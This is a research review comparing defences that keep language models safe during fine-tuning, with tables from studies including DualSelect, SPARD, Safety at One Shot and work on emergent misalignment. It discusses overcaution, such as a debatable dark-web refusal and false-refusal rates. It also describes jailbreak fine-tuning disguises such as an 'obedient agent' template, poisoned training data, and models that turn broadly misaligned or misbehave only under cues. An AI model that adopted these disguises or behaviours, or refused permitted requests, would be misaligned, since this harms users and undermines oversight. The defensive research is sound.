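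(The paper's abstract reports a 41 per cent reduction in harmfulness from 0.05 per cent additional data. The result that fits this figure used 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000.)

Behaviour-aware sampling would choose the same examples for mathematics as for medicine. The model tested also seems to have had no safety training beforehand, so the results may not apply to aligned models. Bianchi and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

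### Matching the task's format

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, start with the same safety examples for every task. They give another language model some of the customer's data and have it paraphrase the safety examples in the same format and style. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions, the harmful requests and refusals take that form too.

This method is meant to defend against customers who disguise an attack as an ordinary task. One disguise puts each harmless question into a template in which the model is an "absolutely obedient agent" that always agrees to carry out instructions. Another rewrites each question as a command. OpenAI's moderation model flagged at most 0.61 per cent of the examples in any disguised dataset.

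Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical problems, and mixed in safety examples at a rate of 10 per cent. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) on plainly harmful instructions.

| Format of the task data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matched format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obedient agent | 56.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
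| Commands | 29.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Commands and obedient agent | 28.3 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on data divided equally among the three disguises, ordinary safety examples raised the ASR from 7.5 per cent to 27.9 per cent, while matched examples reduced it to zero. Matched examples usually brought the ASR below 5 per cent when mixed in at a rate of only 1 per cent. Ordinary examples did not bring it below 40 per cent against the strongest disguise, even at a rate of 50 per cent.

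One possible explanation comes from BackdoorAlign, which teaches a model to refuse when it sees a secret prefix. A malicious template could do the reverse, teaching the model to comply whenever the template is present. Refusals inside the template would directly contradict that link, while refusals in an ordinary format would do little to break it.

Matching the format has drawbacks. Models trained this way usually refused more harmless prompts than those trained on ordinary safety examples, though fewer than the original Llama model did. The company also has to rewrite its safety examples for every customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that a customer could craft data to make the paraphrasing model write harmful answers instead of safe ones.

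For harmless tasks in their usual format, the experiments show little need to choose safety examples to suit the task. The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful instructions was zero after one epoch of training on each of the seven tasks. The results show that safety examples should suit the form of the data when someone may be using that form as an attack, but not that mathematics and medicine need examples that refuse different requests.

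### Similar, but not too similar

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, choose safety examples by their content. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proposed DualSelect.) In one experiment, they mixed school mathematics with 10 per cent harmful examples and tried safety examples at several levels of similarity to the combined data. The ASR was 68.8 per cent with the least similar safety examples, fell to 11.4 per cent as similarity increased, then rose to 16.6 per cent with the most similar. They suggest that the most similar examples were too much like one another and left many kinds of harm uncovered.

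SPARD therefore looks for a set that is both relevant and varied. The probability of choosing a set $C$ is

$$P(C) \propto \det(L_C)\prod_{i \in C} q_i^{2\beta}$$

where $q_i$ is the similarity of safety example $i$ to the closest example in the fine-tuning data, and $\beta$ controls how much relevance counts. The matrix $L_C$ records how similar the chosen examples are to one another, and its determinant shrinks as they become more alike. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$.

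Suppose $\beta$ is 1. Two examples with relevance 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.95 to each other together score about 0.06. Replacing one with an example of relevance 0.7 and a similarity of only 0.2 to the remaining one raises the score to about 0.38, so SPARD would usually prefer the less relevant but more varied pair.

The experiment is less informative about tasks than it seems, because the similarity score compares each safety example with the closest example in the fine-tuning data, which include the harmful examples. A refusal to help with a burglary probably resembles a harmful example about burglary more closely than it resembles a mathematics problem. Some of the safety examples came from BeaverTails, the same collection as the harmful ones. The method may therefore have selected safety examples that counter the attack well. That would be useful to a company under attack, but it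 is little evidence of how fine-tuning on mathematics affects refusals.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Hsiung and colleagues, who found that safety training before fine-tuning usually protected a model less when the safety data resembled the task. The one exception was a task made up of harmful pairs. SPARD's experiment also used the safety examples during fine-tuning, when they could directly counteract the harmful ones.

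### DualSelect: choosing both sets together

DualSelect, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, compares gradients instead of text. It looks for safety examples that the current task training is most likely to undermine, then for task examples that conflict least with them. Chen and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{w}\max_{p}\; \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task},i} + \lambda\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe},j} - \mu\cos\bigl(g_{\text{task}}(w),\, g_{\text{safe}}(p)\bigr)$$

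Each $w_i$ is 1 if the method keeps task example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and each $p_j$ is defined the same way for safety example $j$. The two gradients are averages over the chosen examples, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are fixed weights.

The maximisation selects safety examples that have a high loss and gradients that oppose the task gradient. The minimisation selects task examples that have a low loss and gradients that agree with those of the chosen safety examples. The number of examples selected in each case is fixed, so neither objective can be improved by keeping all the examples or none.

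Trying every combination is impossible, even with a few hundred examples. DualSelect instead holds one set still while it scores the other. The score for a safety example is

$$a_j = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe},j} - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g_{\text{safe},j},\, g_{\text{task}})$$

Suppose the weights are equal. Example A has a loss of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the task gradient, so its score is 0.9. Example B has a loss of 1.0 and a cosine of −0.5, so its score is 1.5. B is selected even though the model currently does worse on A, because training on the task already tends to lower the loss on A and raise it on B.

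The score for a task example is

$$b_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task},i} - \mu\cos(g_{\text{task},i},\, g_{\text{safe}})$$

and this time the lowest scores win. With $\mu = 1$, a task example with a loss of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. An easier example, with a loss of 0.8 and a cosine of −0.4, scores 1.2 and is more likely to be dropped.

Chen and colleagues derive both scores from a version of the problem in which every example has a fractional weight and a temperature $\gamma$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Each safety example's weight is proportional to $e^{a_j/\gamma}$. At a temperature of 1, B would get about 65 per cent of the weight and A 35 per cent, while at 0.1, B would get almost all of it. The actual method uses the scores only to rank the examples.

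Training works as follows.

1. Train briefly on the task alone and save the average task gradient.
2. At the start of each epoch, score the whole pool of safety examples against the saved task gradient and keep the top 10 per cent. Save their average gradient, $g_{\text{safe}}$.
3. For each batch, score the task examples against the saved safety gradient. Keep the best whole examples until they contain about 90 per cent of the batch's answer tokens.
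4. Change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}})$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction.
5. At the end of the epoch, save the average gradient of the task examples that were kept, and return to step 2.

### Weaknesses in the scores and the correction

The loss in the safety score can be high because fine-tuning has weakened a refusal, or because the stored answer is one that the aligned model would never have given. DualSelect takes its safety examples from Anthropic's public dialogue data, which contain some odd answers. In one example, the reply to "Tell me something bad" is "I don't understand what you're asking for." A high loss on such an answer doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

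Measuring the rise in loss since fine-tuning began, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that needs only prompts. It measures the KL divergence from the aligned model, so it also captures only the change, but they don't use it in their main experiments.

The task score has the same problem as the lighter version of SEAL. Suppose $\mu = 1$. A difficult mathematics problem with a loss of 2.0 and no conflict scores 2.0, while an easy example with a loss of 0.8 and a cosine of −0.5 scores only 1.3. DualSelect would keep the easy example even though it conflicts with safety and the difficult one doesn't.

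The correction adds a fixed multiple of the safety gradient, as plain mixing does, without calculating how much each step needs. In the earlier example with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2), a $\rho$ of 0.2 gives (2.8, 1.4), the same result as projection. But for the task gradient (3, −1), it gives (2.8, −0.6), which still conflicts with the safety gradient. Removing that conflict would require a $\rho$ of at least 1.0. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a fixed $\rho$ of 0.2 worked best. About 72 per cent of the training steps then agreed with the saved safety gradient, up from 59 per cent without the correction, but more than a quarter still conflicted. Raising $\rho$ to 0.8 increased the share that agreed to 79 per cent but made the model slightly less safe. The saved gradient also becomes outdated during each epoch, so a step that agrees with it may still weaken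 the model's current refusals.

### Do different tasks select different examples?

Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and RedOrca, the dataset from the SEAL study. For each of several batches, they chose the safety examples with the highest scores. They then measured the overlap between each pair of selections (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either). It averaged 0.19, compared with a reported 0.010 for random selections.

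The figure for random selections looks too low. Two random selections, each a tenth of the pool, would share 1 per cent of the pool and together cover 19 per cent, an overlap of about 0.053. The reported figure would be right if the researchers had chosen only about 2 per cent of the pool for this test. If they chose a tenth, an overlap of 0.19 means that about 32 per cent of the examples chosen for one batch were also chosen for another, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The selections would still have a common core, but it would be less striking than the published comparison suggests.

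We also can't tell from the overlap whether the differences come from the task. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so two batches of mathematics problems might also select different examples. A more relevant test grouped the batches into reasoning, coding, writing, question answering and mathematics. The selected examples covered different mixtures of harm for different groups, which is the best direct evidence that different tasks put different parts of a model's safety training at risk. That evidence would be stronger with a measure of how much the mixture varies between batches in the same group.

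In another test, the researchers trained the model for 50 steps with each way of choosing safety examples and measured its KL divergence from the aligned model on 1,024 separate safety prompts. Compared with training on the task alone, examples chosen to suit the task reduced the median divergence by 0.046, and fixed examples reduced it by 0.025. The difference is real but small. If a model were choosing between only two words, lowering the probability of a refusal word from 0.9 to 0.79 would produce a divergence of about 0.046, and lowering it to 0.82 would produce about 0.025.

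### The controlled test

The most informative experiment kept the task examples fixed and changed only the safety examples. The safety average below is the mean of the win rates on HH and HEx-PHI against plain fine-tuning, where 50 means no difference.

| How the safety examples were chosen | When | HH | HEx-PHI | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Once | 81.5 | 80.1 | 80.83 |
| At random | Every epoch | 82.9 | 80.6 | 81.71 |
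| Highest loss | Once | 84.2 | 81.7 | 82.94 |
| High loss and conflict with the task | Once | 86.2 | 82.8 | 84.48 |
| High loss and agreement with the task | Every epoch | 85.3 | 82.5 | 83.86 |
| High loss and conflict with the task (DualSelect) | Every epoch | 91.1 | 84.9 | 87.98 |

Choosing examples well clearly helped, and conflict with the task was a better guide than agreement. But the best fixed set, which scored 84.48, was already chosen using the task gradient. Choosing again as the model changed added another 3.5 points, but that is different from choosing examples to suit the task. When examples were chosen only once, considering conflict improved the score by just 1.5 points over using loss alone.

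The experiments lack a control that chooses the highest-loss examples again at every epoch without using the task gradient. This would have shown how much of DualSelect's advantage comes from updating the selection as the model changes. Choosing again for every batch gave no further benefit, with a safety average of 87.92, so the differences between batches in the overlap test seem to matter little in practice.

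Two features of the test also favoured DualSelect. It had picked the fixed task examples during its own run, to agree with its own safety examples. The safety examples came from the same family of Anthropic data as the HH test, where DualSelect beat the best fixed set by 4.9 points, compared with 2.1 points on HEx-PHI.

Tests that removed parts of the full method suggest that selecting the safety examples matters. The safety average fell to 79.60 without this selection, to 81.41 without task scoring, and to 82.36 without the gradient correction. Using the whole pool instead of the top tenth also made the results worse.

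All these tests used RedOrca, about a fifth of which is potentially unsafe. As with SPARD, the safety examples that conflict most with such data may be those that best address its unsafe part. Chen and colleagues also trained models with DualSelect on mathematics alone but did not repeat the controlled test for those models.

### The case for a single example

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, January 2026) makes almost the opposite claim, that one generic safety example is enough for any task. The paper comes from largely the same group that developed SPF. Its method lets fine-tuning finish and damage the model's safety, then trains the model for ten more epochs on a single refusal much like the one SPF uses.

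The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning and after this repair. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 23.6% for Mistral and 12.1% for Qwen2.5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama: damaged | Llama: repaired | Mistral: damaged | Mistral: repaired | Qwen: damaged | Qwen: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pairs | 95.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
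| Obedient agent | 84.5 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 15.5 | 90.3 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics | 7.6 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful pairs | 93.6 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 96.4 | 10.0 |

The repair made every model as safe as it was originally, or slightly safer, whatever the task, and the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics did not change. It worked even when the harmful data contained the same question with a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

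Some safety examples worked better than others. After training on harmful pairs, a Llama-2 model had an ASR of 95.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues repaired it with examples about different kinds of harm. A refusal about illegal activity lowered the ASR to 0.6 per cent, but refusals about malware and personal financial advice left it at 16.4 and 15.2 per cent. Three general refusals lowered it to between zero and 0.3 per cent.

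The successful example also came from a search through 256 candidates for one that would make the repaired model resemble the aligned model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on task prompts. Choosing well therefore mattered here too, but a company would have to choose only once.

The paper does not show whether the repaired models refuse too much, because its tests of mathematics, database queries and general knowledge rarely include borderline requests. In a related experiment, the researchers moved a model's weights directly along the main safety directions. Moving them slightly too far made the model refuse harmless requests and sharply reduced its task performance.

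### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Safety examples used during fine-tuning compete with task data that may keep pulling the model the other way, while those used afterwards do not. This could explain why ordinary safety examples only partly countered the obedient-agent template in Eiras and colleagues' experiments, while one ordinary refusal undid a similar attack after fine-tuning had ended.

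The starting model matters as well. If much of the earlier safety training survives fine-tuning, as Guo and colleagues' results suggest, a single example may be enough to reactivate it. The model Pham and colleagues trained probably had no earlier safety training, so it would have had to learn about each kind of harm from the examples.

But DualSelect and *Safety at One Shot* also measure different things. DualSelect's overlap score measures how many examples two selections share. *Safety at One Shot* measures whether the gradient of one example spans the same directions as the average gradient of the whole safety set. On the 0-to-1 scale that the same group used for SPF, the three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models.

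Both findings could be true. For example, a model could have three weights and two safety examples, P and Q, with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the gradient is (−2, 1, 3) for mathematics and (1, −2, 3) for code, mathematics conflicts only with P and code only with Q. DualSelect would then choose P for mathematics and Q for code, with no overlap, provided P and Q have the same loss. But a method that blocked updates along both safety gradients would reduce either task gradient to (0, 0, 3) without using any information about the task.

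In a real model, one example can supply several directions, and SPF blocks 10 to 20 of them. DualSelect averages the gradients of its chosen examples and adds the result to each step, so choosing the right examples matters more. Whether a method needs task-specific examples may therefore depend on how it uses them.

The evidence that one example covers all the important directions is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report overlap scores only for general refusals, all of which worked well. If the refusal about malware also scored about 0.9, the score could not explain why it worked so much worse. They also give no score for an unrelated example, such as a mathematics problem. Their 256 refusals probably contain several thousand tokens, enough to span most of the directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows. If the measurement included all of those directions, almost any example would score highly.

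Swapping safety examples between tasks would test the dispute more directly. Researchers could choose one set for mathematics and another for medical advice, using harmless data for both tasks, and then train each task with each set. If the sets worked equally well on both tasks, there would be little reason to choose them separately. Researchers could then measure the overlap between the directions that the two sets span to see whether different examples protected the same part of the model.

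## Which approach does best when they are tested side by side?

Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test several kinds of protection under the same conditions. In each, the authors conclude that their own method did best. Their results for the other methods are more informative, because they had less of a stake in how those ranked against one another.

### DualSelect, filters and plain mixing

Chen and colleagues compared DualSelect, which chooses safety examples and task examples together, with four filters and with SafeInstr, which simply mixes in safety examples. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models with one to eight billion weights, either on RedOrca, about a fifth of which is potentially unsafe, or on school mathematics. DualSelect and the filters kept 90 per cent of the answer text. SafeInstr added 2 or 3 per cent in safety examples.

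The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All the figures are win rates against the plainly fine-tuned model, except for accuracy in mathematics.

| Method | RedOrca: HH | RedOrca: HEx-PHI | RedOrca: safety average | RedOrca: ordinary instructions | Mathematics: safety average | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.7 |
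| Random selection | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.59 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
| SafeInstr | 54.1 | 59.1 | 56.60 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 79.4 |
| SEAL | 62.5 | 65.6 | 64.04 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 79.7 |
| LARF | 65.7 | 68.9 | 67.29 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| TOSS | 78.8 | 85.4 | 82.10 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| SQSD | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.18 | 63.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| DualSelect | 91.1 | 84.9 | 87.98 | 64.9 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

DualSelect had the highest safety average for all three models on both datasets. Its smallest lead was 5.1 points on RedOrca and 3.3 points on mathematics.

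Chen and colleagues also measured the attack success rate (ASR) and false-refusal rate, both as percentages, and the compute used on RedOrca relative to plain fine-tuning.

| Method | RedOrca: ASR | RedOrca: false refusals | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: false refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 | 4.7 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 1.00 |
| Random selection | 49.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
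| SafeInstr | 47.2 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| SEAL | 39.1 | 6.8 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 2.05 |
| LARF | 35.6 | 6.2 | 29.1 | 5.8 | 1.05 |
| TOSS | 21.9 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 1.72 |
| SQSD | 20.6 | 7.7 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 1.86 |
| DualSelect | 15.8 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 1.34 |

On RedOrca, DualSelect cut the attack success rate by 37 percentage points and raised false refusals by only 1.1 points. TOSS was nearly as safe but refused almost twice as many harmless prompts. SafeInstr did worse than DualSelect on both measures.

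The compute figures are for a single training run. A company with many customers could reuse parts of the other methods, such as SEAL's trained selector or the extra models that TOSS uses for scoring, which would narrow or reverse DualSelect's compute advantage.

### What the win rates measure

A win rate against the plainly fine-tuned model measures how much a method improves on a model that fine-tuning has made less safe. Chen and colleagues did not report scores for the original aligned model, so the results do not show how much of its safety each method preserved. With DualSelect, the Llama model still gave unsafe answers to about one in six harmful prompts after training on RedOrca.

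The win rates also reflect more than whether an answer is safe. Suppose a judge looked only at that, and called a tie when both answers were safe or both unsafe. A tie counts as half a win, so the win rate would be

$$50 + \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{method}}}{2}$$

For DualSelect on RedOrca, this gives 50 + (52.8 − 15.8)/2, or 68.5, whereas its win rate on HEx-PHI was 84.9. The ASR may come from different prompts than the win rate, but much of the gap probably comes from pairs where both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and the judge preferred one for another reason. Chen and colleagues told the judge to prefer answers that were "safer and still appropriately helpful", so a refusal that offers other help could beat a blunt one.

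One of their examples shows how debatable such judgements can be. When a user asks where to find the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach, the SEAL model explains what it is and how people usually get to it. The DualSelect model refuses and offers advice on online safety, which Chen and colleagues present as the better answer. But visiting the dark web is legal in many countries, so others would call this a false refusal. Their false-refusal rate would probably miss such cases, because it is measured on ordinary instructions, not on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

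### Where DualSelect's lead comes from

On RedOrca, DualSelect led on the HH test but not on HEx-PHI, where it was narrowly beaten by TOSS for the Llama and Qwen models and by SQSD for the Gemma model. DualSelect's safety examples are similar to the HH test, which may have helped it there. On mathematics, it led on both safety tests.

The large gap between DualSelect and SafeInstr is also weak evidence for choosing safety examples to suit the task. In the controlled test that replaced its chosen safety examples with a fixed random set, DualSelect still filtered the task data and scored 80.83, keeping about 24 points of its 31-point lead over SafeInstr.

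SafeInstr also used very little safety data. Its cost of 0.93 suggests that it trained on 90 per cent of the task data, like random selection, plus about 3 per cent of safety examples. Those examples made almost no difference to the safety average on RedOrca, which was 56.60 with them and 56.59 without. DualSelect adds 0.2 times the safety gradient to every step. If the task and safety gradients are similar in size, its safety examples have roughly seven to ten times as much influence as SafeInstr's. Giving plain mixing a similar weight would have made the comparison fairer.

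The filters were at a different disadvantage, because DualSelect trains on safety examples as well as filtering the task data, while SEAL, LARF, TOSS and SQSD only filter. Adding plain mixing of safety examples had made SEAL safer in its original study, but Chen and colleagues did not test any such combination.

Applying an SPF-style correction to the task examples that DualSelect had selected gave a safety average of 80.30. A version of SOT, which reweights the task data by comparing them with safe and harmful examples, scored 78.52.

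These results are hard to interpret. DualSelect scored 82.36 with no gradient correction, so both the SPF-style correction and the correction from random safety examples seem to have made the model slightly less safe. Poor answers in the safety data could explain the drop with random examples. SPF did much better in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, where it reduced the ASR to zero on mathematics mixed with harmful pairs, so the adapted version may not have worked as the original does.

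### Defences against heavily poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their chance-constrained method, which limits how many safety examples the model may do much worse on, against seven other defences. The task data had 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Two of the defences, Vaccine and Booster, harden the model before fine-tuning. SafeGrad removes conflicting parts of each task gradient and adds a safety gradient, and SaLoRA blocks a safety direction that it calculates once, before fine-tuning.

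A moderation model judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts, and the table shows the percentage it classed as harmful, along with accuracy in mathematics. The researchers trained the "aligned" model on safe answers before fine-tuning it.

| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews: harmful | Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics: harmful | Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics: accuracy |
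|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 35.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 89.4 | 35.5 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 | 69.7 | 37.8 | 84.3 | 14.0 |
| Booster | 66.5 | 71.5 | 42.7 | 90.8 | 34.2 |
| Lisa | 48.9 | 53.2 | 29.0 | 84.8 | 42.7 |
| SaLoRA | 54.0 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 33.3 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3 | 35.8 | 13.5 | 77.8 | 17.3 |
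| AsFT | 37.1 | 34.8 | 13.8 | 79.6 | 20.5 |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

The chance-constrained method was the safest on film reviews, where every method reached at least 94 per cent accuracy with the Qwen model. On mathematics, a harder test, Safe LoRA and AsFT kept harmful answers near the aligned model's level, but Qwen learned no mathematics with either. The chance-constrained method did somewhat better, although its accuracy was slightly below the 28.0 per cent that Qwen had scored before the initial safety training. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 11 points). Another table in the paper gives only 14.0 per cent for the same task and model.

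SaLoRA gave the Qwen model almost no protection, whereas SafeGrad, which recalculates its correction at every step, helped considerably. This fits the earlier argument that fixed safety directions go out of date as the model changes. But SafeGrad also trains the model towards its original behaviour, so recalculating the correction may not explain the whole difference.

The best method depends on how much harmful data a company expects. When Entesari and Fazlyab reduced the harmful share of the mathematics data to 5 per cent, Qwen gave harmful answers to 41.5 per cent of prompts with SafeGrad and 38.6 per cent with their own method. Its accuracy was 62.3 per cent with SafeGrad and 39.5 per cent with theirs. Many developers would accept a harmful-answer rate three points higher in exchange for 23 more points of accuracy. When half the data was harmful, SafeGrad's rate was 13.5 points higher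 than their method's, which is harder to justify.

The methods also differ in speed. Lisa took about as long per step as plain fine-tuning, while the chance-constrained method took twice as long, SafeGrad 2.4 times as long and AsFT 3.7 times as long.

### Starting from a safer model

Entesari and Fazlyab separately tested Antibody, a 2026 defence that acts both before and during fine-tuning. After Antibody's initial safety training, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to 20.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 35.0 per cent after the standard safety training. Antibody's training ran for 20 epochs instead of three, which may partly explain the lower starting rate.

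After fine-tuning on film reviews with half the data harmful, the figure was 27.3 per cent with Antibody and 34.0 per cent with the chance-constrained method. The order reversed on mathematics, where the figure was 51.9 per cent with Antibody and 36.0 per cent with the chance-constrained method.

Entesari and Fazlyab then applied their method to the safer Antibody model. On film reviews, the model's share of harmful answers rose from 20.4 to 37.8 per cent, a worse result than with the standard starting model. They suggest that the loss on stored safe answers does not capture all the safety that Antibody had added. They also had not adjusted the method's settings for the new model. So although the method kept a mediocre model at its original level of safety, it may not do the same for a safer one.

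### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause problems other than weaker refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called *emergent misalignment*.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent it. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, using 5,400 examples for each subject. They tested these defences:

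- a KL penalty
- LDIFS, a penalty on changes to the model's internal states
- a *persona vector*, which pushes the model's internal states towards an "evil" personality during training, so that the weights do not have to learn it
- an *inoculation prompt*, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- harmless instructions with good answers, mixed in at 5 per cent.

For the last of these, they either picked the examples at random or used a score. The score compares each example's loss under the aligned model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}$, with its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}$:

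$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 2.0 under the misaligned ones scores about 1, so it is a good example of something that misaligned models would not say. The researchers left out refusals, because including them led to more incoherent answers.

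The table gives percentages of answers, averaged here over the four subjects. The last column shows how often the model gave the bad answers it had been trained to give.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
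| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues treat a high figure in the last column as good because it means the defence still lets the model learn its task. A company might not want the model to learn the task if it turned out to be giving bad medical advice.

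The KL penalty worked much better than it had in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study of jailbreaks, where it made little difference. Kaczér and colleagues set its strength to 0.1, a hundred times the earlier value, which supports the suspicion that the earlier penalty was too weak. But the stronger penalty also blocked some learning. On a task that changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols such as plus and minus, models without the penalty solved 30 to 38 per cent of the problems, while the model with it solved at most 1 per cent. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6 per cent with it and 41.6 per cent without it.

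The persona vector was safest, but it badly disrupted training when the researchers rewarded a smaller model for correct answers in mathematics. This training raised accuracy from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent without a defence, but lowered it to 38.3 per cent with the vector at the strength used in the main tests. Mixing in harmless examples did not interfere with the training.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected harmless examples are the best overall choice. They chose these examples without using the fine-tuning data, so the selection was not tailored to the task. The selected examples prevented 95 per cent of the misalignment, compared with 88 per cent for random ones, but each figure comes from a single run. None of the examples contained refusals, so the results provide little evidence about whether this method would preserve a model's refusals.

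### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Several results hold across studies. Strong limits on how much a model can change tend to keep it safe but can stop it from learning. The KL penalty did this with the altered arithmetic, and AsFT and Safe LoRA did it with ordinary mathematics. AsFT showed the same weakness in Kim, Won and colleagues' tests. TOSS beat SEAL on HEx-PHI by about 19 points in the TOSS paper's test on RedOrca and by about 20 in Chen and colleagues' test.

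Other rankings change with the data. Chen and colleagues found TOSS much safer than LARF. But Wu and colleagues found LARF safer on average in tests on the harmless Dolly dataset, even when they used the model being fine-tuned to score the data.

The ranking of plain mixing and SEAL also reversed between studies. SEAL was safer in Chen and colleagues' test, but plain mixing was far safer in the *Shape it Up!* study. The amount of safety data may explain this, as safe examples made up about 9 per cent of the combined data in that study, around three or four times SafeInstr's share.

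Some disagreements between studies have no obvious explanation. In Li and colleagues' own tests on mathematics, LARF barely beat random removal for two Llama models. Chen and colleagues removed half as large a share of their mathematics data, yet LARF beat random removal by 7.8 points. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, Vaccine and Booster left the Qwen model less safe than plain fine-tuning did, but in Lu and colleagues' study of SBR, they made models somewhat safer.

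### The shortage of independent tests

Researchers who propose a method usually know how to get the best from it and choose the test conditions. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, tried different settings for their own method on film reviews with half the data harmful, which was also one of their main tests, but mostly copied the settings for rival defences from the original papers. Independent tests can be much less favourable, as Lee and colleagues showed when they retested the method that freezes safety layers.

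Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 recent defences in *SafeTuneBed* and found that more than 60 per cent had been tested on a combination of datasets used for no other defence. To make comparisons easier, they built a shared set of tests that covers seven tasks, including mathematics, database queries and conversation summaries, and lets researchers add controlled amounts of harmful data.

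Hossain and colleagues did not propose a defence of their own, so they had none to favour in their benchmark. But they demonstrated it on only Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA, along with ordinary LoRA training, and it appeared before DualSelect, SPF and the chance-constrained method. It also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is safe.

### Judges, hidden triggers and small models

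Chen and colleagues repeated their RedOrca comparison with three automatic judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and DualSelect had the highest safety average every time. For the Llama model, the rank correlation between the OpenAI and Anthropic judges was 0.96, which is what results when two neighbours in a ranking of seven methods swap places. This makes it unlikely that one judge's biases decided the order. But judges can agree on a ranking and still disagree about how safe a model is. All three also followed the same instructions, so a flaw in those instructions would affect them all. Chen and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

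The absolute figures vary far more. Entesari and Fazlyab counted more than half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers as harmful before fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues counted only a few per cent. Entesari and Fazlyab used different prompts and counted an answer as harmful if a moderation model gave it a harm probability above 0.4. The median probability for these answers was 0.435, so a slightly higher threshold would have reclassified many of them.

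Ordinary tests can also miss problems that appear only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data, can leave a model that behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from its original training. For instance, a model trained on insecure code might pass a test of everyday questions but fail when the same questions resemble coding tasks. Kaczér and colleagues' main test used 24 general questions, so it may have missed some of this behaviour.

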